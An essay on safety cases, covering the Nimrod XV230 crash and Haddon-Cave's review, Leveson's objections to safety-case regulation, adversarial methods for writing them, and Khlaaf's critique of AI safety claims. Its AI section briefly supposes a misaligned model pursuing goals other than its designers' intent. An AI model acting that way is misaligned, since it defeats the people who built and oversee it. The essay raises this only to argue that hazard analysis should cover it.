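# Safety engineers' critiques of safety cases and what they imply for AI

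## What is a safety case, and how did the Nimrod's fail?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. British operators of nuclear sites, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft write safety cases to satisfy their regulators. The companies that train and release the most capable AI models have started to write them too. The shared idea is that whoever runs a dangerous system should have to explain why it is safe enough, and somebody else should be able to check the explanation.

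Some of the sharpest criticism of safety cases comes from people who study accidents. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister and later a judge, investigated the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft and found that its safety case was nearly worthless. He wanted the method reformed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opposed basing US regulation on safety cases. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, has written about what is missing from claims that AI systems are safe.

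### Claim, argument, evidence and context

The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, guidance for operators from Britain's military air regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, draws heavily on Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. In his scheme, the writer of a safety case starts with a broad claim, such as that an aircraft is safe to fly and its crews fly it safely. Nobody can prove that directly, so the writer splits it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to settle. The evidence may be a test result, a calculation or a maintenance record. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and the context is the conditions under which the claim should hold.

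Suppose a hot-air pipe runs through a bay that fuel could reach. This is a hazard, meaning a state of a system that leads to an accident in bad enough conditions. The safety case's author might claim that the risk of fire in the bay is acceptably low, and cite the leak records of the nearby fuel couplings and the pipe's surface temperature as evidence. The argument explains why those figures make a fire unlikely enough. The context includes how long the pipe stays hot. If crews run it hot for a whole flight instead of a few minutes at engine start, the same evidence no longer supports the claim.

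Kelly thought that authors often neglect the argument, collecting evidence but leaving the reader to work out what it proves. Unlike a safety case, a system card, the report that an AI developer publishes on a model's tests and safeguards, need not include an argument that the model is safe for a particular use and setting.

Kelly also distinguished the safety case from the safety case report. The safety case is the whole argument with all its supporting material, while the report summarises it at a particular point in time. An organisation can produce a polished report with no convincing argument behind it.

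### Why Britain adopted safety cases

Until 1974, British law on safety at work was largely prescriptive, meaning it told the applicant which features to build or which procedures to follow. Officials wrote the rules industry by industry, usually after an accident, and could not keep up with new technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 grew out of a review by Lord Robens and introduced goal-based regulation, which sets a safety goal and leaves the applicant to show how to meet it, often with a safety case. The Act did not itself require safety cases, but they spread through high-risk industries as a way of showing compliance. Nuclear licensing had already required them since 1965.

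The Piper Alpha disaster led the offshore oil industry to adopt safety cases. On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fires destroyed the North Sea production platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who chaired the public inquiry, found that compliance with detailed rules had not been enough for safety. A prescriptive rule can even do harm. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) describes a rule on firefighting water that seemed sensible but proved counter-productive, because concentrating the available water where it mattered would have been far more effective.

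Cullen wanted the people whom a failure would hurt to organise safety themselves. He described the safety case as how an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities", and as part of a continuing dialogue with the regulator. The 1992 regulations put some of his main recommendations into law, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Zotov credits the new regime with ending a run of major accidents in the North Sea. The timing is consistent with that claim, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from the effects of the industry's other changes after Piper Alpha.

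Goal-based regulation leaves the analysis to the operator, so it depends on the operator doing it, but nobody did it properly for the Nimrod.

### The loss of XV230

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft based on the De Havilland Comet airliner. XV230 was the first to enter RAF service, in October 1969. On 2 September 2006, it refuelled from a tanker aircraft and turned towards a surveillance task over Afghanistan. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* describes what followed. Eleven minutes after the refuelling, the crew reported warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute, the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew turned for Kandahar and sent a Mayday. They last made radio contact five minutes after the first warning, and shortly afterwards a Harrier pilot above them reported that the Nimrod had exploded.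 All 14 people on board died.

The Defence Secretary appointed Haddon-Cave to look into the broader causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review*, went before Parliament in October 2009 as House of Commons paper HC 1025. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces its executive summary. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the ignition source was a duct carrying hot air through a compartment called the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay. He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed through a valve ahead of the bay during the refuelling. From there it could run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through joints and seals. He thought the next most likely source was a leaking fuel coupling.

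If the overflow explanation is right, no part of the aircraft broke. The valve and the duct worked as designed, and the crew flew correctly. The danger came from the arrangement of the parts, which the manufacturers had built up in three steps: the original duct in about 1969, its extension to an extra cooling pack in about 1979, and permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. Engineers who checked each part for faults could easily have missed the danger. A safety case was well suited to finding it, because writing one means asking what could go wrong with the whole aircraft as crews actually use it.

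### What happened to hazard H73

The ministry made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

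BAE Systems had listed the fatal danger, a fire hazard from the hot duct, as hazard H73. Its staff did not assess the hazard properly and left it "Open" and "Unclassified", meaning they had neither shown that it was under control nor settled how serious it was. They left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified, many with only a vague recommendation of further work. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately concealed how much remained undone. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to a nuclear industry conference, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

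The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project and did not read the company's reports carefully. It then had to rate the hazards BAE Systems had left outstanding, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave judged that H73 was plainly not tolerable. According to Army Technology, George Baber, who had led the team, told the coroner's inquest that the assessment had graded an explosion in the dry bay "improbable" and should have graded it higher.

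QinetiQ's job was to catch such mistakes, but it sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting and signed off BAE Systems' work without having read any of the company's reports. Nobody had done a sound analysis of H73 before its status changed from unfinished to acceptable.

The safety case also described the aircraft incorrectly, and some of the errors were directly relevant to the fire. The Military Aviation Authority sets out the main ones.

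| Entry in the safety case | The aircraft in service |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the zone. | The zone had neither. |
| The duct is in use only during engine start. | Crews used it routinely throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning. |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps, some parts of the ducting had none, and some of it was in poor condition. |
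| A fuel coupling leaks about once in a million flying hours. | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006. |

The entry on fire suppression was especially harmful, because a reader who believes that a system will put out any fire has less reason to study how one might start. Aircrew would have spotted the error about the duct, and maintainers would have spotted the one about leaks. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped prepare the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

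### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave traced these lapses to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved treated the safety case as a matter of writing down what they already knew. Psychologists use the term "confirmation bias" for the tendency to seek and credit evidence for what one already believes.

The Nimrod's thirty years of flying were some evidence that it was safe, but much of that flying came before the permanent refuelling equipment was fitted, and before the late 1990s, when the RAF began to use the ageing fleet much more heavily over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. The record also contained warnings. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had alarmed no one. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have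 been a "wake up call".

The ministry was also under pressure to do more work with less money. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the Review's thirteenth chapter, describes a logistics organisation ordered to cut its output costs by 20% in five years while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan added to its work. In 1998 a review team had warned that the Nimrod force was trying to sustain its old level of activity with far fewer people. Officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave held that the pressure partly explained the project team's neglect of the safety case but did not excuse it. The pressure also limits what the accident can prove about safety cases, since a team so distracted might have botched any other kind of safety analysis.

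His main finding about the method was favourable. He concluded that if the authors had drawn up the safety case with proper skill, care and attention, they would have identified and dealt with the fire risks, and XV230 would have survived. Although he was judging with hindsight, this claim has solid support, because H73 was already on the list and competent analysts had only to finish assessing it. They did not need to find the path from the refuelling valve to the bay, which the safety case missed altogether. Dealing with the hot duct would have removed the most probable ignition source, whichever of the two places the fuel came from.

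### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. He called the result "paper safety", meaning documents that describe a system as safe while the danger remains. He listed twelve shortcomings, which have a few common causes.

Much of the trouble came from who wrote the safety cases. Project teams routinely hired outside consultants, some of whom had never visited the type of aircraft they were writing about, and left out the crews and mechanics who knew it best. The consultants wrote at great length (Haddon-Cave mentions a "thud factor") to justify their fees, which were out of proportion to the risks.

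Safety case authors also wrote to comply, and tended to give the customer the answer it wanted. They argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking how it might be unsafe, so the conclusion became, in Haddon-Cave's phrase, a self-fulfilling prophecy. Auditors might have corrected this, but they checked whether the authors had followed the right process and did not examine the substance.

The finished safety cases were of little use to a reader. Their language was obscure, and they gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Those for older aircraft drew on design papers from decades earlier and left out wear and corrosion. Once complete, they were filed away. The full Nimrod safety case was available from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

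Lord Cullen had heard similar criticisms outside the armed forces, at his later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One witness, a former inspector of railways, complained that auditors chased paper trails and that people seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Kelly, an advocate of safety cases, described seven traps in "Are Safety Cases Working?" (2008), an article that Haddon-Cave recommended to anyone who produced safety cases. Four overlap closely with the Nimrod findings: authors treat the document as the goal, fill in a routine template, smooth over awkward details, or leave the finished document unused. The other three go beyond those findings.

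- **The apologetic safety case.** The authors start after the design is settled, when changing it would cost too much, and so they look for reasons to accept whatever they find. The Nimrod's authors started more than thirty years after the design.
- **The imbalance of skills.** An organisation trains people to build safety cases and forgets to train anyone to attack them.
- **The illusion of pictures.** Authors often draw the argument as a chart of linked boxes, in a format called Goal Structured Notation. Readers take a large and colourful chart for a strong argument.

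Haddon-Cave had seen charts that were yards long, and warned of "false comfort in complexity".

### The remedy, and what the ministry did with it

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases, but make them shorter and bring them in-house. Each type of aircraft would have one "Risk Case" for its whole life, which the regulator would own. The regulator and the armed services, rather than industry, would write and maintain it, and front-line maintainers and operators would have a major role. It should be accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". He chose the new name to emphasize that the exercise is about managing risk, not assuming safety.

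He also wanted a new definition, "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable", the British standard under which an operator must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The definition may matter more than the name, because authors who have to show that a system is safe are tempted to play down an open hazard. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid, whose concerns Haddon-Cave shared, wanted authors to argue that the risks are controlled and to point out where more work is needed.

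The ban on outsourcing fits the evidence less well. In his 2017 speech Haddon-Cave said that the ministry had "entirely outsourced" the Nimrod safety case, but according to the Review itself, the ministry's team carried out the last phase and rated H73 "Tolerable". Moving all the work in-house would have given this overstretched team more to do. Involving the crews and mechanics at Kinloss is the more promising half of the recommendation, because they could have supplied what the team lacked.

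In *Nimrod Review*, a December statement, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority. The Military Aviation Authority, which the ministry set up in 2010, does not use his new name for the document. It still calls it a safety case and defines it as a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe. Once an aircraft is in service, the person accountable for flying it owns the safety case. The regulator stays separate so that no one both prepares the argument and declares it acceptable. This seems sounder than Haddon-Cave's version, in which the regulator would own the safety case, because a regulator is badly placed to reject a case it owns.

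Haddon-Cave still defended safety cases in 2017, calling them "invaluable" and "here to stay", but he granted that in some fields they had become part of the problem. The Military Aviation Authority still requires a safety case for every military aircraft, but it has found that too many of them are collections of evidence with no coherent argument linking it to the claim.

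## What does Nancy Leveson object to, and do the objections hold?

In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing a vast oil spill. Leveson advised the presidential commission on the disaster and helped write its report. Many people were urging the United States to adopt safety cases, and the commission recommended them. Leveson read everything she could find about safety cases and decided that the country should not base its regulation on them.

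Leveson (2011) set out her objections at length in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Leveson (2014) summarized them as four points in *NYTimes*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. Confirmation bias distorts both safety cases and the reviews of them. Regulators cannot be expert in every argument an applicant might invent. US agencies do not have enough staff. And nobody has shown that safety cases work better than the alternatives.

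Leveson defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe, and has in mind a regime in which the applicant chooses how to argue. Some of her opponents were defending a different kind of document. Les Chambers, an engineer, had written a safety case for a control system in an underground railway. It described what the project had planned, what it had done and the evidence for it, and railway standards prescribed most of the engineering process. Leveson replied that everybody writes a final report like that and that it needs no special name.

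Peter Wilkinson helped develop Britain's offshore safety case regime after Piper Alpha and was later the main architect of Australia's offshore safety regulator. In his review of Leveson's paper, also titled *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, he points out that British and Australian law combines safety cases with prescriptive rules, as Lord Cullen recommended. Leveson's objections apply most strongly to a purer system, in which the safety case replaces required procedures.

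After the paper came out, government employees, company lawyers and engineers began calling Leveson, and she came to believe that certain American companies saw safety cases as a way to escape existing standards and save the cost of rigorous hazard analysis. Wilkinson answers that the British regime came from Cullen's inquiry, not from a wish to cut costs, and that companies found it neither cheap nor easy to comply with. Both may be right, since the United States could still adopt a weaker version of a regime that was demanding in Britain.

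### Confirmation bias

Leveson first objects that confirmation bias misleads reviewers as well as the people who write safety cases. The Nimrod is her main example, but she also says most of the published safety cases she has seen were incorrect.

In a later message in the *NYTimes* discussion, Leveson argued that prescriptive regulation avoids confirmation bias because an applicant who must follow a specific process does not choose which information to give the regulator.

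This gives prescription too much credit. Somebody still has to judge whether the required process suits the system, and Wilkinson notes that the message of a prescriptive regime to companies is in effect "follow these rules and you will be safe". Somebody also has to report whether the applicant followed the process. Chambers observed that a company can produce beautiful records of a review that found nothing useful, and that under any regime it can be selective about the facts it gives a regulator.

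Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, went further and doubted that confirmation bias matters much to assessors. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), he cited a study which found that it played no role in people's ability to detect logical fallacies. That does not answer Leveson, because a safety case can be free of fallacies and still omit a hazard or misdescribe the system. Ladkin argued more convincingly elsewhere in the paper that assessors also judge documents under civil aerospace certification, so any bias should affect them equally under both approaches.

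Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a real danger for safety cases, and says this is why the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much weight on rigorous challenge by the regulator. His answer depends on the regulator having the skill and time to do this, and Leveson also disputes that it does. Another possible remedy is to make the people who write the safety case look for reasons why the system might be unsafe.

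### Arguing that the system is unsafe

Chris Hobbs, who works for BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, tested whether the notation used for a safety argument influences the argument's structure (*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, 2015). In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019), he cites the experiment as "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation, the linked-box format, leads to confirmation bias. He explains that an analyst using the notation sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. If he is right, part of the bias comes from a common way of writing safety cases, which authors could change without giving up the safety case. However, a change in an argument's structure does not by itself mean that its author has missed a hazard.

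His company's experience is more informative on that point. QNX prepared safety cases for its operating system in 2010 and in every year from 2012 to 2016, and all six satisfied outside auditors. For the 2018 certification, it asked its engineers to argue that the system was unsafe, record every doubt and try to eliminate each one. They found more than twenty problems that the earlier work had missed. Some were trivial, but others took time to fix, and the company had to send the certification body thirteen requests setting out how it would deal with them.

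One of the problems concerned a rule that required programmers to publish the results of an automated check with every code change they submitted for review. In earlier years, the safety case team had asked programmers whether they were following this rule. The programmers said yes, and an audit of some randomly chosen reviews supported their answer. In 2018, the team instead asked whether anyone could think of a time when they hadn't followed it. Some programmers then recalled that when a reviewer sent code back for changes, they did not always publish new results with the revised version. They had worried about this for some time but had never had a chance to mention it.

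The example supports Leveson's warning about confirmation bias, but it is evidence against her claim that a required process is immune to it. It is only one company's account of its own method. Nobody at QNX prepared a conventional safety case in 2018 for comparison, and Hobbs concedes that ordinary audits could have found every problem he describes. They had not done so in six attempts, though, so the new question is the most likely reason the problems were found.

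An organisation can go further and build a counter-case, an argument that the system is not safe. Its writers gather the best support they can for that conclusion, rather than just looking for small gaps in the safety case. The safety case's writers must then refute the counter-case or change the system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends a similar exchange of argument and challenge for AI developers, who may set out to show that their systems are safe when they should be assessing whether they are.

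Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, builds the challenge into the writing. Richard Hawkins, a safety researcher at York, accepts that confirmation bias is a weakness of current practice and blames the habit of leaving criticism to a reviewer at the end. His method has six stages:

1. The authors propose one level of the argument, splitting a claim into smaller ones.
2. They look for significant challenges to it. A challenge may be evidence that a claim is false, or a reason why the evidence does not support the claim even if the claim is true.
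3. They decide how to respond to each challenge.
4. They make the necessary changes, then return to the first stage for the next level down.
5. People who did not write the safety case review it.
6. The operator watches for new evidence against the safety case once the system is in use, and updates it.

Hawkins and co-authors illustrate the method with an infusion pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. Their first draft of the argument claims that the pump is safe for routine use because its makers have dealt with three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. They then challenge this draft.

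| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured. | Add an argument for trusting the document, based on who wrote and reviewed it. |
| Users may modify the pump. | Reject the challenge, because tests show that the pump is tamper-proof. |
| Users may not follow the user's guide. | Require training, and audits of how people use the pump. |
| The list of hazards may be incomplete. | Justify the way the authors compiled it, and set up a system for reporting new hazards. |
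| Patients have had allergic reactions to the materials in earlier pumps. | Add allergic reaction as a fourth hazard, with its own claim. |

The third challenge is the kind of question that could have exposed the Nimrod safety case's error about the hot duct, but the method helps only if people carry it out. Hawkins made up the pump example to explain the method, and he says the method still needs trials on more complex systems and by independent authors. The people who write the safety case also choose which challenges are significant, so their bias could return at that point. The independent review in the fifth stage therefore remains essential.

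Reviewers also need a clear record of the challenges, which engineers often call "defeaters". Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, found that authors still record defeaters in an ad hoc and inconsistent way that makes them hard to review, and proposed a standard form.

### What regulators would have to know

Leveson's second objection is that if applicants can argue however they like, the regulator must be able to judge any argument they bring. She doubts that many people, herself included, could do this well, or that those who could would work for a government salary. Regulators might accept arguments that sound good.

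Leveson describes a European regulator who told her that he could not do his job without probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate the chance of an accident from the chances of the failures that could lead to it. The systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to understand in detail, so they accepted applicants' calculations that a system would meet its target. When Leveson asked how they could tell whether the calculations were even reasonable without understanding the design, he had no answer. She adds that outsiders could not judge the calculations either, because most of the design details are proprietary.

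Complexity also makes prescriptive regulation difficult. Leveson testified on offshore safety after Deepwater Horizon, and her testimony appears in the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*. She said that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, "cannot possibly" oversee in detail the design and manufacture of an airliner's millions of parts. The agency relies on designated experts, some of whom work for the company they are checking.

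Prescriptive regulation moves much of the judgment to the people who write the rules. They need to understand the technology well enough to know which procedures will make it safe, but they can do this once for a whole industry, while a regulator reading safety cases must do it for every applicant. This saves work when the technology is stable. But in the Embedded interview *Paint the Iceberg Yellow*, Hobbs said that a new standard takes 10 to 15 years to bring in, so prescriptive rules for software can force engineers to use outdated techniques.

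Regulators can also narrow the range of arguments they accept. Andrew Rae, then a safety researcher at York, thought railways might be the one industry that used safety cases properly. He noted that a long history of regulation had shaped the arguments and evidence in them. Leveson's objection is much weaker in an industry like that than in one where each applicant must invent an argument for a new kind of system.

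### How many inspectors it would take

Leveson compared offshore regulators to show the scale of the staffing problem. Norway had about 100 people doing audit and compliance work on 105 installations, all with a master's degree or equivalent training. In the United States, two agencies shared about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. To match Norway's ratio, they would have needed more than 3,300. Britain, she said, had about as many inspectors as rigs.

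The figures are not adjusted for the size of an installation or the difficulty of inspecting it, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap of more than fifty to one. A regulator with so few people could not have given each safety case the rigorous challenge that Wilkinson relies on. He says himself that British and Australian regulators seem to have had higher status and better pay than American ones, at least in the past.

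Leveson says that prescriptive regulation needs fewer people, but she gives no figure, and the comparison cannot establish one. An inspector with 58 installations will also struggle to check whether companies are obeying detailed rules. Her numbers are a good reason not to introduce safety cases without paying for people to review them, but a weaker reason to prefer prescriptive regulation.

### Whether safety cases work better

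Leveson's last objection is that advocates of safety cases have offered "vigorous handwaving" instead of scientific evidence. She points out that industries with some of the best safety records do not use safety cases. American airlines fly about 10 million flights a year and very rarely have a major accident. The US Navy lost a submarine every two or three years on average until 1963, when the loss of the *Thresher* led it to create SUBSAFE, a strict submarine safety programme. Leveson said in her testimony that the Navy had lost none since. She left out the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968, although the Navy had not certified it under SUBSAFE.

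Wilkinson does not think submarines are a useful comparison for oil rigs. One organisation runs the whole submarine fleet, which has only a few classes of vessel. Many companies run offshore installations, which range from floating drilling rigs to fixed steel platforms, and even platforms that look similar usually differ in design and equipment. He argues that prescription works for the Navy because its submarines are so alike. This is a fair point about submarines, but it does not apply to civil aviation, where many airlines fly many types of aircraft.

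He also challenges the 2011 paper's claim that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Leveson gave no source for it, and he says the published North Sea figures do not support it. But the figures he cites begin only in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime did, so they cannot show whether the regime made the North Sea safer. Drilling for oil at sea is dangerous anyway, so even a high accident rate would prove little without a comparison with similar work under other rules.

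Leveson knew that such comparisons are unreliable. When a member of the mailing list mentioned Britain's good workplace safety record, she replied that the record predated safety cases by at least a century, and that linking national accident rates to a style of regulation was "dicey at best". The same caution applies to her own examples of airlines and submarines, which differ from oil rigs in many ways besides regulation.

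Wilkinson complains that Leveson neglected the most relevant study, the consultancy Vectra's 2003 literature review on how people saw Britain's safety case regime. Vectra found good support for the view that the regime made organisations better at identifying and controlling hazards, sometimes because they were examining their operations systematically for the first time. Views on whether it improved safety culture were mixed, though generally positive, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. This is evidence that safety cases can make people think about danger, which is what Cullen wanted from them. But it is mostly evidence about perceptions, and people who have spent years on a safety case may be inclined to believe it was worthwhile.

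Rae's opinion, which Leveson quoted with approval in the mailing list discussion, was more awkward for the defenders. He saw no reason why properly done safety cases should not be better than prescriptive regulation, because under prescription somebody still has to ask whether the rules suit the system, and there is no way to record the answer. But he was not convinced that any industry, except possibly railways, was consistently doing them properly. He compared them to a car that is very safe below 40 mph but that everyone drives at 50, and said that at some point its maker has to stop calling it a safe car. The comparison weakens Haddon-Cave's defence that a competent safety case would have saved the Nimrod, since a regulator choosing a method needs to know how it performs when ordinary users apply it.

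Ten years after Leveson's paper, York researchers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins conceded much of her point in *Safety Cases* (2021). They judged the evidence for the value of safety cases to be weak. The main study of safety cases' effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners, and reports of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". Their concession is especially significant because York did much to develop the method. They rejected some criticisms, such as the claim that authors only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but accepted that confirmation bias was a credible concern.

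They also pointed out that hardly anyone has measured whether other safety activities work, so a regulator cannot assume that prescriptive rules are better proven than safety cases. Habli and colleagues wanted researchers to ask where, when and how safety cases do better than the alternatives. They sketched a study that would count safety incidents over five years to compare a structured safety argument with a detailed list of hazards and with the documents that an aviation software standard requires. They suggested that a more rigorous argument might make little difference to conventional braking software but reduce incidents in software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. If so, safety cases would be most useful for unfamiliar systems, where regulators have the least experience to draw on when writing rules.

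### What Leveson would have instead

In her testimony, Leveson called for safety to be designed into a system from the beginning, because "it cannot be argued in after the fact". She sees safety as a problem of control. Accidents can happen even when no component has failed, because nothing in the design or the organisation keeps the system within safe limits. Engineers therefore need to identify those limits early and make sure something enforces them.

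Leveson wanted an independent body to set standards for the offshore industry, and she wanted companies to make more use of systematic hazard analysis. Each company would have a safety management system, a defined set of responsibilities and checks running from senior managers down to the equipment. The company would place safety engineers where they could advise on decisions as work went on, and it would analyse the hazards of any significant change before making it. Regulators would supervise, perhaps using designated experts as the FAA does, and the industry would police itself through a body like the one American nuclear operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident.

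Much of this is compatible with a safety case. Like Cullen, Leveson thought that companies should carry the main responsibility for safety, and a good safety case would draw on the same hazard analysis. But she would make the analysis compulsory and would not let an applicant substitute an argument for it. This is a sound condition for any safety case regime, and Wilkinson says that mature regimes already apply most of the recommendations in Leveson's paper.

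Her alternative also has weaknesses. A designated expert who works for the company under review may face the same pressure to approve its product as the author of a safety case does. Prescription also works only if the industry knows what to prescribe. Leveson was surprised to find that offshore drilling had no standard for cementing a well, and that companies had failed to agree even on weak guidelines for managing safety.

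## What does Heidy Khlaaf say AI safety claims lack?

Heidy Khlaaf came to AI from industries where safety cases are routine. She has led safety audits of critical software and worked on systems ranging from drones to large nuclear power plants. In 2023 she directed machine learning assurance at Trail of Bits, a security consultancy. She is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that often criticises AI companies.

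Unlike Leveson, Khlaaf supports safety cases. She described them approvingly in *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, her comments to the US telecommunications agency on how to hold AI developers to account. In the goal-based regime she described, a company gets a licence only if its safety case satisfies the regulator. The company also needs evidence that its engineers followed recognised standards, and an independent party must examine the product. So, like Wilkinson, she would combine safety cases with prescriptive rules. She thought the full process too rigorous for AI that does nothing critical, and wanted AI policy to follow the existing practices of each sector.

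Khlaaf argues that AI developers use safety engineering terms without doing the work those terms describe. They rarely specify where a system will operate or how much risk is acceptable, and their safety claims are often not about safety.

### Why an aligned model may be unsafe

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a model's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, classes this as a system requirement, which in engineering means a statement of what a system should do to satisfy the people it serves. Safety means keeping the system from harming people, property or the environment. A system can cause harm while working exactly as its designers wanted, as the Nimrod's hot-air duct did when it set the aircraft on fire.

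Khlaaf argues that good intentions do not remove the need for a risk assessment, because a complex system can do harm in ways its designers never considered. A model aligned with human values, including not hurting people, could therefore still be unsafe. She is right, but alignment still matters to safety. She counts failures to carry out the designers' intent as safety concerns, and a model that pursues some other goal has failed in this way. A hazard analysis of an AI system should therefore cover misalignment, even though Khlaaf denies that alignment is a subset of safety.

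Khlaaf is also wary of techniques borrowed from hardware. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will break by counting how often similar valves have broken, but software fails because of design flaws, not wear. Machine learning adds another difficulty because designers decide how a model learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf therefore rejected fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to the failures of individual parts, as unsuitable for AI. Two years later, she and a co-author listed it among the established methods that AI developers were wrong to replace. The two positions are consistent if the technique is meant for the system around a model and not for the model itself.

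### Stating where the system will operate

Khlaaf's main proposal is to borrow the operational design domain from self-driving cars. This is the set of stated conditions in which a system should work and its developer claims it is safe. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in a storm, so the developer has to state which conditions the claim covers. Aviation regulators likewise certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, rather than vehicles in general. General-purpose AI models usually have no such limits. Khlaaf argues that they have too many possible uses for anyone to assess their overall safety, and that developers should assess each intended use separately.

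In Khlaaf's method, assessors first specify the application, then consider the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could come, the groups that discrimination law protects, and the assets at stake. They list the hazards that combinations of these create and rate each one for severity and likelihood. They add safeguards, rate the hazards again, and repeat until no undesirable risk remains. One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training images do not properly represent some groups of patients. It is more likely to miss a cancer when a doctor uses it on a patient who is not white. She rates this hazard "critical" and "probable".

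The method gives very different results for two uses of the same language model. Suppose a company offers its model to programmers as a coding assistant and to hospitals as a tool for summarising patients' records.

| | Coding assistant | Medical assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Stated conditions | Professional programmers use it for office software, and a colleague reviews every change. | Hospital doctors use it for adult patients and can consult the full record. |
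| A hazard | The finished software contains a security flaw that the model introduced. | A doctor is relying on a summary that omits a drug allergy. |
| Possible accident | An attacker steals customers' data. | The patient has a fatal reaction. |
| Evidence needed | The rate of serious flaws that remain after normal review, on similar projects | The rate of dangerous omissions in real records, for each group of patients, and trials of how often doctors notice them |
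| A change that invalidates the claim | A programmer uses the model to write braking software. | A children's ward adopts the tool. |

The hospital would learn almost nothing from excellent results in the first column, and a high mark in a medical examination would not be enough either. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) cites research in which small changes to the wording of medical questions cut language models' accuracy by up to 38%. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, but the hospital would still have to test the tool on its own records and with its own doctors.

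### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Even a perfect list of hazards doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of AI Now, argue that AI developers have taken it upon themselves to decide this. Their 2025 paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, is mainly about military AI. In it, they accuse developers of "safety revisionism", which means replacing established safety terms and methods with vaguer ones that make AI easier to deploy.

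Khlaaf and Myers West give "red-teaming" as one example. In computer security, it means staging an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs, which tests something else. Another example is the safety case. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to setting a target for a model's safeguards on the basis of a safety case. Khlaaf and Myers West call this backwards, because a safety case should show that a system meets a target already set.

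They take their account of how to set the target from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy technical experts should estimate risks and society should decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the everyday risk that people normally accept. Such a limit, above which a system is unacceptable, is called a risk threshold. Khlaaf had told the telecommunications agency that legislatures and regulators should help set these thresholds for AI. If they set none, she argued, society implicitly accepts whatever thresholds suit the companies. She would let companies decide alone only where AI could do little harm.

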